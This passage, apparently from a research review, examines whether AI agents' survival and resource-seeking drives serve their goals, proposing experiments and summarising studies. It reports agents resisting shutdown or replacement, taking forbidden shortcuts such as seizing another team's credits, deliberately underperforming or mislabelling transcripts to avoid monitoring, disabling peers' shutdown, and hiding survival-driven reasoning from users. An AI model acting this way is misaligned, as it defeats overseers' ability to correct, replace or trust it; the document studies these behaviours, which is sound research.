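Independent drives can also trade off if they draw on the same limited time or money. Suppose a robot has two unconnected urges, to guard its plug and to earn money, and divides 100 minutes between them. If guarding becomes slower, the robot may have less time left for earning, for reasons unrelated to its goal.

Some ways of scoring build in the same effect. If an experimenter records the share of time an agent spends on each drive, the shares must add up to one, so one can grow only if another shrinks. *The Motivational Value Systems Questionnaire (MVSQ)*, an analysis of a questionnaire that makes people rank their motives, reports that k scores with a fixed total have an average correlation of −1/(k − 1). For five drives, this distortion produces an average correlation of −0.25 even if the drives are unconnected inside the agent.

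Economists deal with a related problem by adjusting the budget. *Budget Constraints Affect Male Rats' Choices between Differently Priced Commodities* (van Wingerden, Marx and Kalenscher, 2015) gives the example of a shopper who spends €160 on 30 apples and 10 oranges at €4 each. Apples then go up to €5 and oranges down to €3. The old basket now costs €180, so she has to change what she buys even if she would rather not. This is the income effect. If she gets another €20, she can still afford the old basket, and any remaining change is the substitution effect. The researchers then ran a version with eight rats, which earned chocolate and vanilla soymilk by poking their noses into a hole a set number of times. Adjusting the budget changed how strongly the rats responded to prices. The difference appeared early in the sessions, before the rats ran out of pokes, so a budget can evidently affect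 choices well before it is used up.

Even with this adjustment, an agent with no preferences can pass the test. The economist Gary Becker showed in 1962 that people who choose at random within a budget will, on average, buy less of something when its price rises and their income is adjusted to match. *Choice at Finite Capacity* (2026) calls the slope of demand "a property of the constraint and not of the agent". According to *Becker random behavior and the as-if defense of rational choice theory*, six experiments on consumer demand have used Becker's random shopper as a rival hypothesis.

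A robot can choose at random, as the random shopper does. Suppose each act of guarding or earning takes 5 minutes, and the robot picks at random among the combinations that use up its 100 minutes. On average it guards ten times and earns ten times. Suppose guarding then takes 10 minutes, and the experimenter extends the session to 150 minutes so that the robot can still do ten of each. The robot still spends half its time on each activity on average, so it now guards 7.5 times and earns 15 times. It appears to have substituted money for survival, although it chooses at random and has no drive toward either.

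A better design keeps prices and budget fixed and varies how much the agent's task depends on the agent continuing to run. Both versions give the agent the same time, tools and files, except for one note. In the first version, the note mentions a tested backup that will finish the agent's task if the agent stops. In the second, a note of the same length mentions a backup that belongs to a different project. An agent that protects itself in order to finish its task should do so less in the first version, while an agent with an independent drive to protect itself has no reason to behave differently.

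A confound remains because an agent that guards itself less has more time to earn money and may earn more for that reason alone. The experimenter can remove it by fixing the agent's chance of survival and letting the agent decide only about money.

### The official route and the shortcut

Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) ran the most careful experiment of this kind in *Instrumental Choices*. They gave language-model agents seven tasks like those a remote office assistant might get, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. An agent whose team is running out of cloud-computing credits can request an extension or take credits from another team. An agent whose virtual machine will soon be removed can submit its work through the official tool or tamper with the shutdown controls. The other five shortcuts are drawing on a restricted reserve to make an audit pass, using somebody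 else's high-priority account, overriding a maintenance stop, disabling cost controls to save a training run, and hiding notes for future sessions. Some of the shortcuts are standard examples of acquiring resources or resisting shutdown, while others are related kinds of rule-breaking that the researchers included for comparison.

Each task had eight matched variants. The baseline forbade the shortcut and left the official route open, and another variant added only that somebody was watching. The other changes had the following effects, in percentage points.

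| Change | Compared with | Effect on use of the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Official route blocked | Baseline | +15.7 |
| Shortcut permitted | Baseline | +6.2 |
| Rule about the shortcut left vague | Baseline | +4.8 |
| Success described as critical | Baseline | 0.0 |
| Existential framing added | Critical success | −0.5 |
| Shortcut made useless | Shortcut permitted and useful | −7.6 |

Ten models attempted every variant of every task three times, for a total of 1,680 samples. Programs checked the state of the files and services afterwards, so the main scores don't depend on what the agents wrote about their motives. Agents took the shortcut in 86 samples (5.1 per cent), a count that reflects two corrections made by hand.

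Blocking the official route raised the count from 4 in 210 to 37 in 210. In one such run, a GLM-5.1 agent faced a shortfall of 900 credits. It reduced the shortfall to 500 by scaling down its own team's services, but an extension would take 72 hours to request and it had only six. It took the 500 credits from another team and wrote that the finance department would reconcile the transfer later. GPT-5.5, facing the same shortfall, reported it and left the task unfinished. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues used other models to review the 86 cases, and the review supported a task-directed shortcut in 83 of them. In 74 of the 83, the agent had tried the official route first, as the GLM-5.1 agent had.

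Even when the shortcut was permitted, agents used it more often if it was useful. The reported differences imply that they used a permitted shortcut in 17 of 210 samples when it was useful and in one sample when it was useless. If agents had an independent drive to acquire resources or stay switched on, they should have used the useless shortcut more often, since no rule forbade it. Such a drive would also not easily explain the blocked-route result, unless being stuck triggers it.

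Raising the stakes had no effect, but these agents may still act for the sake of the task, because the shortcut could add almost nothing to their chance of success. The high-stakes variants left the official route open, and across all the variants with an open route the agents completed 98.9 per cent of the valid samples. With the route blocked, they completed only 12 per cent. Combining high stakes with a blocked route would be a fairer test, but none of the eight variants does this.

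Of the 86 cases, 57 come from two Gemini models, and 73 come from three tasks. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 never took a shortcut. The researchers warn that the size of the blocked-route effect depends on how these particular tasks block the route and what it takes to get around the block.

They then repeated the blocked condition with the two Gemini models on the three tasks, and the agents took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. Giving the agents an approved way to report the obstacle, which counted as finishing the task, cut this to 4 of 18. A plain reminder of the policy, which offered no new way to finish, also cut it to 4 of 18, so the drop doesn't show that reporting took the place of the shortcut.

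The benchmark shows a convergent drive, or something close to one, replacing an honest route, which is a weaker result than one drive replacing another. It shows that the drive is a means of completing the task, but not that different drives all express one general tendency to seek power. Each of the seven tasks scores only one kind of shortcut, so when an agent couldn't get credits, the experimenters couldn't see whether it turned to another drive instead.

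### Successors as backups

Replacing an AI system with a better one resembles the backup case, with the successor as the backup. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models 1,000 upgrade decisions, each twice. The model was first the system in use, facing replacement by one with better test scores, and then the proposed replacement, with the same scores. The researchers counted how often a model favoured keeping the old system in the first role and replacing it in the second. An agent that judged only by performance would never do this. More than half the models did it in over 40 per cent of scenarios.

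The rate fell as the successor's advantage grew, as expected if survival is partly a means to other goals. It also fell when the prompt described the successor as a fine-tuned version of the present system, from 76.6 to 67.9 per cent for one model, Qwen3-30B-Instruct. Such a successor is more likely to share the agent's goals, so it is a better substitute. The reasoning version of the same model showed a larger drop, from 33.2 to 16.7 per cent, but its baseline had a standard deviation of 14.9 points between runs. Telling it "This is an evaluation" also lowered its rate by nearly as much.

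The bias that remains counts against the idea that survival is purely a means for these models. It may not show a drive to survive either, since a model might simply argue for whichever side the prompt assigns it. *SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar split. When the work was made less likely to fail without the agent, the self-preservation that agents explained by the task fell from 12 to about 6 per cent of episodes, but the kind they explained by their own fate did not fall similarly. Both experiments vary the need for survival and measure self-preservation, but they don't measure whether the agent then wants more or less of anything else.

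### Closing off one drive and measuring another

No published experiment seems to have blocked one drive and then measured another. The review *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) found that the two self-preservation studies it assessed used only acute threats and did not examine slower strategies such as gathering resources. It concluded that the evidence is not yet enough to distinguish instrumental self-preservation from simpler patterns that the scenarios trigger.

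*SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) has the design closest to a cross-drive test. Seven models administered a Linux computer over 2,800 tasks, and five kinds of power-seeking, including self-preservation and resource acquisition, were scored separately. In half the runs the agent learned that it would be terminated if it passed fewer than 70 per cent of its tests. Comparing resource acquisition with and without this threat would approximate a cross-drive test, but the paper reports each kind of power-seeking only as an average over all conditions, and each condition only with the five kinds combined. The combined rate was 2 per cent at baseline (14 of 700 tasks) and 1 per cent with the threat alone (7 of 700). An experiment would need about 2,300 independent tasks in each condition to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a true difference of that size, with the usual 5 per cent risk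 of a false alarm.

The agents could also survive the threat honestly by passing more tests. When its pass rate was too low, Claude Opus 4.6 often went back to fix earlier failures.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports a result that links one drive to another more directly. An agent managing a computing service started extra copies of itself in 90 per cent of runs. An explicit limit on resources cut this to 20 per cent. When the researchers kept the limit and added a threat of shutdown, replication rose to 30 per cent, and expansion beyond what the task needed rose from 0 to 20 per cent. If each rate comes from ten runs, as the round numbers suggest, the increases are only one run and two runs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made no copies under either condition. Even a reliable increase would be ambiguous, because the threat depended on finishing the task. The agent might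 have wanted copies to replace it or to help finish the task, or it might break more rules of every kind under pressure.

Testing the same change in two worlds that call for opposite reactions would remove much of this ambiguity. In both worlds, the agent has a task, faces a 90 per cent risk of accidental shutdown, and may ask for credits. In half the runs, it may also press a switch that cuts the risk to 10 per cent. In the other half, pressing the switch takes the same time but does nothing, and the agent is told so in its instructions. In the first world, credits pay for a backup that works nine times in ten. In the second, credits raise the chance that the original agent has enough computing power from 0.5 to 0.8, but are useless if that agent is shut down.

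| | Credits pay for a backup | Credits help only the original |
|---|---|---|
| **Gain from credits if the switch works** | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| **Gain from credits if the switch is dead** | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| **Drives that serve the goal** | Dead switch raises requests for credits | Dead switch lowers them |
| **Independent drives** | No change | No change |
| **General alarm** | Dead switch raises requests | Dead switch raises requests |

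The gains are based on the assumption that the agent uses the switch when it works. The key result is the reversal between the columns. If a broken switch raised requests from 10 to 30 per cent in the first world and lowered them from 30 to 10 in the second, the two effects would differ by 40 points. An agent that becomes more grasping whenever it is threatened might ask 10 points more often in both worlds, and the difference would be zero. About 60 runs in each cell would be enough to detect a change from 10 to 30 per cent. The experiment should allow the agent to take the credits, because obeying a ban would not show how much it wants them.

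A reversal would still fit an up-to-date list of subgoals, so a test of the unified account has to change an agent's general power without changing what its goal requires. Suppose the goal is to settle in a particular room. If the agent is sure to survive, it can reach two rooms, or five if it holds a key card, and the room it wants is one of the original two. If it doesn't survive, it stays in one fixed room that it doesn't want. On Turner and colleagues' scale, the agent's power is 1/2 with one room, 2/3 with two and 5/6 with five. Survival therefore adds 1/6 to the agent's power without the card and 1/3 with it, but contributes equally to its goal in both cases. An agent that uses general power as a guide should protect itself more when it holds the card, while one that works from a list of subgoals should protect itself equally with or without it.

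The building should be complicated enough that the agent can't easily tell the card is irrelevant, and the experimenter should repeat the test with other favourite rooms.

It would help to try the design first on agents whose motives are known. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (2026) trained agents to maximise a single measure of their control over the environment. In Crafter, a game of gathering and survival, they collected wood and saplings, made tools, and built a house when defending against enemies. These agents' drives all come from that one measure, so they should guard themselves more when they hold the card. The card should make no difference to how much a second group guards itself, if that group is trained with separate fixed rewards for staying alive and for collecting things. If the test can't distinguish the two groups, a null result from a language model would mean very little.

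## Whether an agent gives up its own survival for its goal

An agent that stops resisting shutdown because a backup has arrived is only accepting a small extra risk. If it values survival purely as a means to its goal, it should also be willing to shut itself down permanently whenever that raises its expected success.

Suppose a courier robot has one message to deliver. A safe route delivers it with probability 0.6 and leaves the robot intact. A second route delivers it with probability 0.9 but always destroys the robot. If the robot's only goal is to deliver messages, it takes the second route, because it has no other messages to deliver.

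If a new message arrives every day for ten days, the robot can expect to deliver 6 messages by always taking the safe route, but only 0.9 if it takes the fatal route on the first day. It does best by taking the safe route for nine days and the fatal one on the tenth, which delivers an expected 9 × 0.6 + 0.9 = 6.3 messages. The robot should therefore stop protecting itself on the last day, even though its goal hasn't changed.

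Bostrom's argument that survival is a convergent goal applies only to an agent whose goal extends into the future and who could still advance that goal later. Unless the agent also values survival for its own sake, it has no reason to continue once it can no longer advance the goal. Gallow, who draws an agent's desires at random, finds no general bias towards survival even when Bostrom's conditions hold.

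Even a modest chance of further work changes the robot's choice. Suppose the robot thinks another message will come tomorrow with probability q, and would take the fatal route to deliver that one. Surviving today then adds 0.9q to the value of the safe route, so the robot chooses it if 0.6 + 0.9q is more than 0.9, or q is more than one third. An experimenter who doesn't rule out later work could easily mistake this choice for a drive to survive for its own sake.

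### Measuring a survival drive

Suppose the robot also has a drive to survive that has nothing to do with messages, and let w be that drive's strength, measured in delivered messages. With only one message to deliver, the safe route is now worth 0.6 + w to the robot and the fatal route is still worth 0.9, so it takes the safe route if w exceeds 0.3. The experimenter can measure w by varying the fatal route's chance of success. If the robot takes each route half the time when the fatal one succeeds with probability 0.75, w is about 0.15.

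This example can't measure a w above 0.4, because the fatal route's probability of success can't exceed 1. Making the safe route less likely to succeed, or putting twenty messages in the bag, would extend the scale. The scale should also include negative values, because a robot that takes the fatal route even when that route succeeds with probability 0.5 is destroying itself and delivering fewer messages on average, perhaps because it thinks somebody wants it to.

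| | Last message, fatal route at 0.9 | More messages to come, fatal route at 0.9 | Last message, fatal route at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Survival as a means** | Dies | Lives | Lives |
| **Separate survival drive, w above 0.3** | Lives | Lives | Lives |
| **Power wanted for its own sake** | Lives | Lives | Lives |
| **Obedience or deference** | Dies | Dies | Dies |

The unified account and the subgoal list are both in the top row, so seeing an agent give up its survival for its goal doesn't favor one over the other.

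An agent that wants power for its own sake refuses to be destroyed for its goal, because it can make no choices once destroyed. An agent with a survival drive also refuses. To tell the two apart, the experimenter could make survival mean staying switched on in a locked cupboard forever. The agent that wants power would then have almost nothing to lose by being destroyed, while the agent with a survival drive would still refuse.

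The opposite change might distinguish the unified account from the subgoal list. Suppose the robot would have a large budget and many permissions if it survived, but none of them could help with the message. A limited agent that uses general power as a rough guide might hesitate longer over the sacrifice, while an agent working from a list of subgoals would have no reason to. There seems to be no published experiment on this.

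### Other reasons to refuse, or to agree

An agent may refuse for reasons other than a drive to survive. It may have several final goals, as Thorstad notes in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, so predicting whether it will pursue survival requires assumptions about what those goals are and how much weight each one carries. Respect for people's wishes might favour shutdown, while other goals might favour staying on. For example, a courier may be reluctant to wreck its employer's expensive robot, and the measured w would then include the value it places on the robot.

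Thorstad also examines a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley about an agent that can leave a shutdown button alone or make it more or less likely that somebody presses it. Thornley makes six assumptions about how the agent ranks lotteries and plans ahead, including that it cares only about what follows from tampering with the button, not about the tampering itself. Such an agent reliably prevents or causes the press, depending on whether it prefers what would happen with the button unpressed or pressed. The theorem therefore predicts the courier's sacrifice as firmly as it predicts resistance to shutdown, although people usually cite it as a reason to expect resistance.

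Thorstad objects that the situation changes once a person asks the agent to shut down. The request is evidence that continuing to run may end badly, so the agent may come to prefer being off. An agent that cares about human wishes will also care whether it honours a request or sabotages it. Thorstad's dog would rather eat something it has found on a walk, but drops it when told to. In the sacrifice test, the experimenter should therefore avoid ordering the agent to die, because an agent that complies may be doing so because it was told to.

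The arithmetic would fail for an agent with no preference between lives of different lengths. Cullen and colleagues, whose work Thorstad discusses, trained such agents. In Thorstad's example, an agent collects coins in a game that lasts two steps, or five if it presses a button. An agent trained this way chooses between the short and long games at random, even when the long game offers far more coins, and then collects as many coins as it can. As a courier, it would presumably take the fatal route about half the time, however well that route worked. It would therefore often fail to make a useful sacrifice even though it has no survival drive.

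### An order to walk through poison

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, put eight language models from 2024 and 2025 into a grid world where agents spend energy to move and die when it runs out. In one experiment, they told an agent to go north and collect a treasure within 20 steps. In half the trials, there was a safe path. In the others, the agent had to cross a poison zone and was warned that it would "die soon" if it stepped on the poison.

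| Model | Compliance, safe path | Compliance, poison |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro** | 100% | 100% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | 100% | 83% |
| **GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku** | 100% | 33% |
| **GPT-4o-mini** | 50% | 33% |

Masumori and Ikegami don't give the number of trials, but every percentage is a multiple of one sixth, and the averages and standard deviations fit six trials per model in each condition. If that is right, GPT-4o's fall from 100 to 33 per cent means six trials against two, and chance alone would produce a difference that large about 6 per cent of the time. Pooled over all eight models, compliance fell from 45 of 48 trials to 31 of 48, which is much less likely to be due to chance.

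A bigger problem is that the agents' deaths did nothing for the goal. Most models advanced 14 squares on the safe path. Even the three models that always complied advanced only 6.7 squares on average through the poison, so they seem to have died about halfway to the treasure, and "compliance" evidently meant walking into the poison.

The agents could not be sure of that beforehand, because "soon" might have left them enough time. There was no other way to the treasure, so an agent that wanted only the treasure had nothing to lose by trying. A refusal therefore shows only that w was greater than the agent's estimate of its chance of arriving. If it put that chance at 2 per cent, even a very weak attachment to life would keep it out. The models that crossed may have been devoted to the treasure or just following instructions.

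Wording also mattered a good deal. In another of Masumori and Ikegami's experiments, two agents had little energy left and no food anywhere, and either could kill the other for its energy. GPT-4o attacked in 83 per cent of trials, but in 17 per cent when the prompt included a sentence telling it that it was a player in a simulation game. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked in half the trials with either prompt. A value of w measured with one wording may therefore not hold for another.

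Agents sometimes give up survival for reasons unrelated to their task. *Survival at Any Cost?* (Mohamadi and Yavari, 2025) describes a simulation in which agents need power to keep running and can take it from a forbidden grid, which harms humans. One agent reached the final turn with half a unit of power left, tried the shared battery, which was empty, and shut down without ever using the grid. Its drive to survive was weaker than its aversion to using the grid, but we can't tell how it compared with its drive to finish a task.

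### Agents asked to accept their own removal

The tests in SurvAIval, by Zhang and colleagues, come closer to the courier's choice. A simulated person raises a problem, and the agent discovers with its own tools that the right step will get it shut down, replaced, restricted or retrained. The person then leaves the decision to the agent and says nothing more. In one scenario, a hospital pharmacy agent has to report a safety incident caused by its own dose checks, knowing that the report will lead to its deactivation. Nobody orders the agent to accept deactivation, which avoids Thorstad's difficulty about requests. But the sacrifice serves the person or organisation the agent works for, and this may not match the goal in the agent's instructions. Some agents that refuse to take the right step could therefore be protecting their assigned task rather than their own survival.

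Across 15 models and 6,944 episodes, agents protected themselves in 26.4 per cent of episodes. The rate ranged from 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon to 64 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These cases include agents that protested and then complied, but about 85 per cent were more serious, and in 70 per cent of them the right step never happened. Some of the variation between models depends on what counts as self-preservation. Claude Haiku 5.5 protected itself in 61 per cent of episodes, and in 43 per cent of those cases it handed the decision back to the person. Zhang and colleagues treat this as delay because the person had delegated the decision, but they allow that deferring can be reasonable.

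Resistance varied widely with the type of decision. Agents resisted most when asked to give up access or computing power, in 69 per cent of episodes, and this type had the highest rate, or tied for it, in 13 of the 15 models. Reporting their own faults came second, and accepting shutdown was near the middle of the nine types. This ranking is hard to explain by a drive to go on existing, since an agent usually loses less by giving up computing power than by being shut down. It would make more sense if agents cared about resources, or about being able to do their work. However, the types also differ in their stories, and two of the nine have only two scenarios each, so the ranking may not hold in a new set of scenarios.

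When agents resisted, the main reason they gave was their own fate in 37 per cent of cases, the task in 30 per cent and other people in 19 per cent. Zhang and colleagues then rewrote 12 of the scenarios, easing one pressure at a time. In the original versions, agents blocked the right outcome in 24 per cent of episodes. They resisted and cited their own fate in 10 per cent of all episodes, and the task in 12 per cent. The changes, in percentage points, were as follows.

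| Change to the scenario | Blocked outcomes | Resistance citing own fate | Resistance citing the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Restriction replaces permanent deletion** | −12 | −7 | 0 |
| **The work is covered without the agent** | −8 | 0 | −6 |
| **The step happens unless the agent stops it** | −8 | +9 | −3 |
| **The agent gets closer instructions** | −7 | 0 | −6 |
| **The person puts people at risk first** | −7 | +1 | −6 |
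| **The scenario exaggerates the consequences** | −6 | −1 | −4 |
| **A better successor is available** | −5 | −1 | −3 |
| **An outside reviewer will see the log** | −4 | 0 | −3 |

The effects of the better successor and the outside reviewer on blocked outcomes could easily be chance.

In the original scenarios, the fallback had only about a 30 per cent chance of covering the work without the agent, so it makes sense that agents cited the task as their reason for resisting half as often when the fallback was reliable. Replacing deletion with restriction produced the opposite pattern, with agents citing their own fate much less often but the task as often as before. If they had resisted deletion only because the work would suffer, keeping them available in a restricted form should also have made them cite the task less often.

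Without a deletion in the scenario, resistance of all kinds also fell, from 30 to about 21 per cent of episodes, so the agents did not simply switch to another excuse in the text. A fall only in objections to deletion would not have shown this, because agents cannot object to a deletion that is not in the scenario.

Something besides the task therefore seems to drive resistance, though not necessarily in every agent. Replacing deletion with restriction cut blocked outcomes by 39 points for Claude Haiku 5.5, while Gemini 3.1 Pro barely changed under any of the eight revisions. The pooled figures could combine some models that resist because they face deletion with others that resist because work would be left undone, and few models may do both. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which resisted most, doesn't fit either group well. It resisted about equally whether it faced deletion or restriction, and whether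 or not anybody needed it, which looks more like a habit of resisting.

### The same decision with somebody else's fate at stake

Zhang and colleagues also built matched pairs of scenarios in which the agent faces the same decision but who or what is harmed differs.

| Decision | First version | Resistance | Second version | Resistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Uninstall itself and delete its memory** | Nothing else is lost | 10% | Memory holds a clinic's only notes | 54% |
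| **Take a knowledge test** | The score changes nothing | 5% | A high score means deletion | 24% |
| **Label transcripts to train a lie detector** | It will monitor a peer or a person | 7% | It will monitor the agent | 21% |
| **Mark services for a cost cut** | The cut removes the agent | 51% | The cut removes an ordinary tool | 64% |

The first pair is closest to the example of the courier with a single message. When nothing depended on its memory, the coding agent did not resist deletion nine times in ten, which makes a strong survival drive unlikely in that setting. When its memory held the only copy of a free clinic's notes, it resisted 54 per cent of the time. The agents that resisted were protecting something useful, but a good planner would only have told the person about the notes, which was enough to save them. Zhang and colleagues counted an agent as resisting only if it went further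 and kept or copied the memory.

The knowledge test and the transcripts suggest the opposite. When honest work would have left them worse off, agents more often answered questions wrongly on purpose (by 19 points) or labelled deceptive transcripts as honest (by 14 points). They did the assigned job worse to protect themselves, which an agent with w = 0 and no goal beyond that job would never do.

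In the cost-cut scenario, an operations agent had to mark which services must survive, under a rule that excluded one of them. When the excluded service was the agent itself, it broke the rule in 51 per cent of episodes. Agents broke the rule for an ordinary tool 13 points more often, though that difference could be chance, so the 51 per cent rate alone does not show an urge to survive. A sacrifice test should therefore include a version in which something other than the agent would be lost, and count as self-preservation only the extra resistance agents show when they would be lost themselves.

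### Making way for a better model

Migliarini and colleagues vary the size of the benefit in their upgrade decisions, as the courier test requires. The proposed replacement's average score is up to 5 percentage points higher. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest rate of siding with itself both when it was the system in use and when it was the proposed replacement, at 3.5 per cent of scenarios. A version of Grok 4 Fast without extended reasoning had the highest, at 77.7 per cent.

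A model that keeps the old system may be avoiding the drawbacks of switching rather than refusing to sacrifice itself. Migliarini and colleagues therefore also asked models to decide as outside arbiters. When the successor was only slightly better, the arbiters often kept the old system too. As the successor's advantage grew, models chose it when deciding as arbiters, but the more biased ones still kept the old system when deciding as the system in use. The gap between the switching points in the two roles estimates w better than either point alone, although it may still measure a model's advocacy for its assigned side.

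Telling the models to accept replacement removed much of the bias. Qwen3-30B-Instruct's bias rate fell from 76.6 to 32.1 per cent, and the reasoning version's fell from 33.2 to 3.2 per cent. Obedience can therefore look much like a willingness to give up survival. The remaining 32.1 per cent is harder to explain if the model valued survival only as a means to its goal, unless it put its role ahead of the instruction.

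Claude Sonnet 4.5's low score isn't evidence that it treats survival as a means to doing the job well. When Migliarini and colleagues used real models and their published results, it accepted replacement by nearly every challenger, in 51 to 100 per cent of trials. The challengers included GPT-5, which had scored 68.6 per cent on a test of graduate-level science, compared with Claude's 83.4. Accepting a weaker replacement is like taking the fatal route even when it delivers fewer messages, so Claude's w would be below zero. Accepting replacement this readily may be a welcome trait in a machine that people want to be able to replace.

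Gemini 2.5 Pro was more selective about its successor, accepting Gemini 3 Pro in 89 per cent of trials and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 27 per cent. This preference could be instrumental if a successor from the same company is more likely to share the model's goals. But Migliarini and colleagues can't tell whether the preference comes from what the model learned about product families or from deliberate tuning.

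### Models that protect other models

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter, Crispino et al., 2026) tested whether agents would protect another AI system. The agent had a job, such as grading another model's work or managing the server that held its files, and doing it honestly would lead to the other model's shutdown. The agent was never told to protect any model. It learned about the other model, and how well the two had worked together, from past records. All eight models tested protected the other model to some extent, by inflating its grades, switching off the shutdown mechanism or copying its files elsewhere.

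Kahn (2026) reports in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* that Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of a trusted partner model in 99.7 per cent of trials. Claude Haiku 4.5 objected openly and refused to do the job, calling it "unethical". Self-preservation is usually explained by the agent's need to keep running to finish its work. That explanation fits badly here, because the prompts did not stress completing the task, as the team's leader, Dawn Song, told Kahn, and because saving the other model made the assigned work worse.

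*Peer Preservation in LLMs*, a replication with five of the models, gives reason to doubt that this behaviour is loyalty among machines. The replication confirmed that agents bias their judgements in favour of a partner, and more so for a good one. Its researchers then replaced the AI partner with a human employee who might be fired, and in four models they found no significant difference in how much protection the human and the AI received. The exact rates are less certain. Gemini 3 Flash's differed from the published ones by more than 20 percentage points, and when Potter's team ran that model again they also got different results, perhaps because Google had changed it.

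If agents protect colleagues of any kind, some of what looks like a survival drive may be a general reluctance to let anyone come to harm. An agent with this reluctance would refuse to take the courier's fatal route and would also refuse to send a second robot down it. The reluctance would be an independent disposition because it works against the assigned goal, but it would not be specific to the agent's own survival. The transcript test in SurvAIval suggests that agents also have a selfish motive, because they cheated more to escape monitoring themselves than to spare a peer or a person.

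Gemini 3 Pro also disabled its own shutdown more often when another model was present, in 31 per cent of trials compared with 1 per cent when it was alone. Kahn quotes reasoning in which Gemini 3 Flash worried that its peer would "lose its partner". Taken at face value, this means that survival now served a new purpose, so the agent wanted it more. Both the unified account and the subgoal list would predict that. However, Potter's team does not know what causes the behaviour, and lists role-playing and patterns copied from training text among the possibilities.

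### How far to trust the reasons agents give

Several of these interpretations depend on what agents wrote about their motives. Zhang and colleagues could check those statements against private reasoning for three models, because they had saved it. In 35 of the 79 episodes in which gpt-oss-120b protected itself, its reasoning was mainly about its own survival, but it told the person so in only 17 of the 35. For this model at least, counting stated reasons will understate how often it was concerned about its own survival.

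The private reasoning has some connection with behaviour. When a model mentioned its own survival and did not dismiss it as a reason, a judge that couldn't see the reasoning found self-preservation in 59 to 73 per cent of episodes, depending on the model. When the model did dismiss it, the figure was 14 to 20 per cent. This doesn't prove that the reasoning caused the behaviour, since a model already inclined to resist might also be more inclined to write about survival.

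Changing the scenario is a firmer check. When restriction replaced deletion, gpt-oss-120b mentioned its own survival in 4 per cent of episodes, against 45 to 67 per cent in every other condition. Blocked outcomes across the 15 models also halved. An outcome counted as blocked only if a judge that read the conversation found self-preservation and fixed rules confirmed from the tool-call record that the right step never happened, so the count still depends partly on what the agents wrote.

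## Whether the drives fade together once the goal is met

If an agent's drives are all means to one goal, reaching that goal should weaken all of them. For example, a courier robot that has delivered its only message no longer has a reason to protect itself or to seek money or a better map. The sacrifice test couldn't show this because it measured only survival.

### The most a means can be worth

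Suppose the chess robot's only goal is to win a particular tournament. Let p be its chance of winning without some means, such as extra computing power. With the means, its chance can't exceed 1, so the means is worth at most

1 − p.

Before the final round, p might be 0.4, and computing power could be worth anything up to 0.6. Once the robot has won the final and the organisers only have to confirm the result, p might be 0.99. Computing power, money, knowledge of opponents and protection from being unplugged are then worth at most 0.01, whether separately or together, because the chance can't exceed 1.

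The cap forces the drives to fade together only near the end. While p is 0.4, money might be worth 0.3 and information 0.05, and one value can rise while the other falls as the tournament goes on.

For survival, p is the robot's chance of winning if somebody switches it off now. Suppose the robot is one move from checkmate and 99 per cent sure to win as things stand. More money can raise its chance of winning by at most 0.01. But it loses if somebody switches it off before it moves, so staying on raises its chance by 0.99, probably more than at any earlier point in the tournament. After the move, staying on adds almost nothing. An agent's drive to survive should therefore be strong just before it meets its goal and fade afterwards.

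### Goals that are hard to finish

Omohundro's original chess robot is designed to win as many games as it can, so it never finishes. Its drives could still fade if later wins counted for less. If the first win is worth 1/2, the second 1/4 and so on, then after ten wins all future wins together are worth less than 1/1000.

An agent may also doubt that it has succeeded. *Superintelligence 12*, an online summary of part of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, gives the example of an agent whose only goal is to make ten paperclips. Once it seems to have made them, making more certain of the count is always worth more to it than doing nothing. The benefit of each further check shrinks quickly, though. If the agent has a 1 per cent chance of having miscounted, and each check lets it find and repair half of the remaining errors, the first check raises its chance of success by 0.5 percentage points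 and the tenth by about 0.001. To check, the agent has to keep running and gather information, but it may not need money. Its drives could therefore fade to different levels even if all of them were only means to its goal.

A test of whether the drives fade together should use a goal whose outcome becomes final at a known time. Gallow's example is an agent that has to fetch a quart of milk as soon as possible, so hoarding resources would only delay it. After delivering the milk, however, the agent could still spend any amount of effort confirming the delivery. If the goal is instead to deliver the milk within ten minutes, nothing the agent does after that time affects whether it succeeded.

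A maximiser will act for even a tiny gain if acting has no downside. A robot that can guard its plug without giving anything up will do so for a one-in-a-million improvement, just as often as when the tournament was at stake. We would see a drive fade only if acting had a downside. If each check in the paperclip example reduced the agent's utility by 0.001, the agent would make three checks and stop, because the fourth would add only about 0.0006.

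The agent must also have to give up the same amount to act on each drive. Suppose every means is still worth 0.01, but the robot gives up 0.001 to guard the plug and 0.02 to earn money. It will stop earning and keep guarding, so the two drives will seem independent even though they weakened equally. An experimenter can avoid this by measuring the most the agent will give up for each means, before and after it reaches the goal.

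### What the accounts predict here

A robot with independent drives to keep its battery full and to collect money stops charging when the battery is full but keeps collecting money. Winning the tournament affects neither drive. An agent that wants power for its own sake would also keep seeking it after winning, because it never wanted power in order to win the tournament.

The subgoal-list account and the unified account both predict that the drives will fade together. Every item was on the list because it helped to win the tournament, so winning removes the reason for all of them. Bostrom remarks that an intelligent agent will routinely want to change its subgoals as it learns more, and learning that it has succeeded is an obvious occasion to do so. Joint fading is therefore evidence that the drives are means, but it barely changes the odds between the two accounts. The timing might help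 a little. An agent that crosses items off one at a time could leave some drives in place, whereas an agent with a single guide should drop everything at once. But an agent with a list might first check whether it still needs the list, and then it too could drop everything at once.

A shared cause could also explain why the drives fade together. Developers train many AI agents to stop when a task is complete. Such an agent may stop acting after its last step, which would make every drive seem to disappear. The experimenter therefore has to keep the agent making choices after the goal is met, for example by asking whether it wants extra credits while idle and what it would give up for them.

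### Making the result worthless

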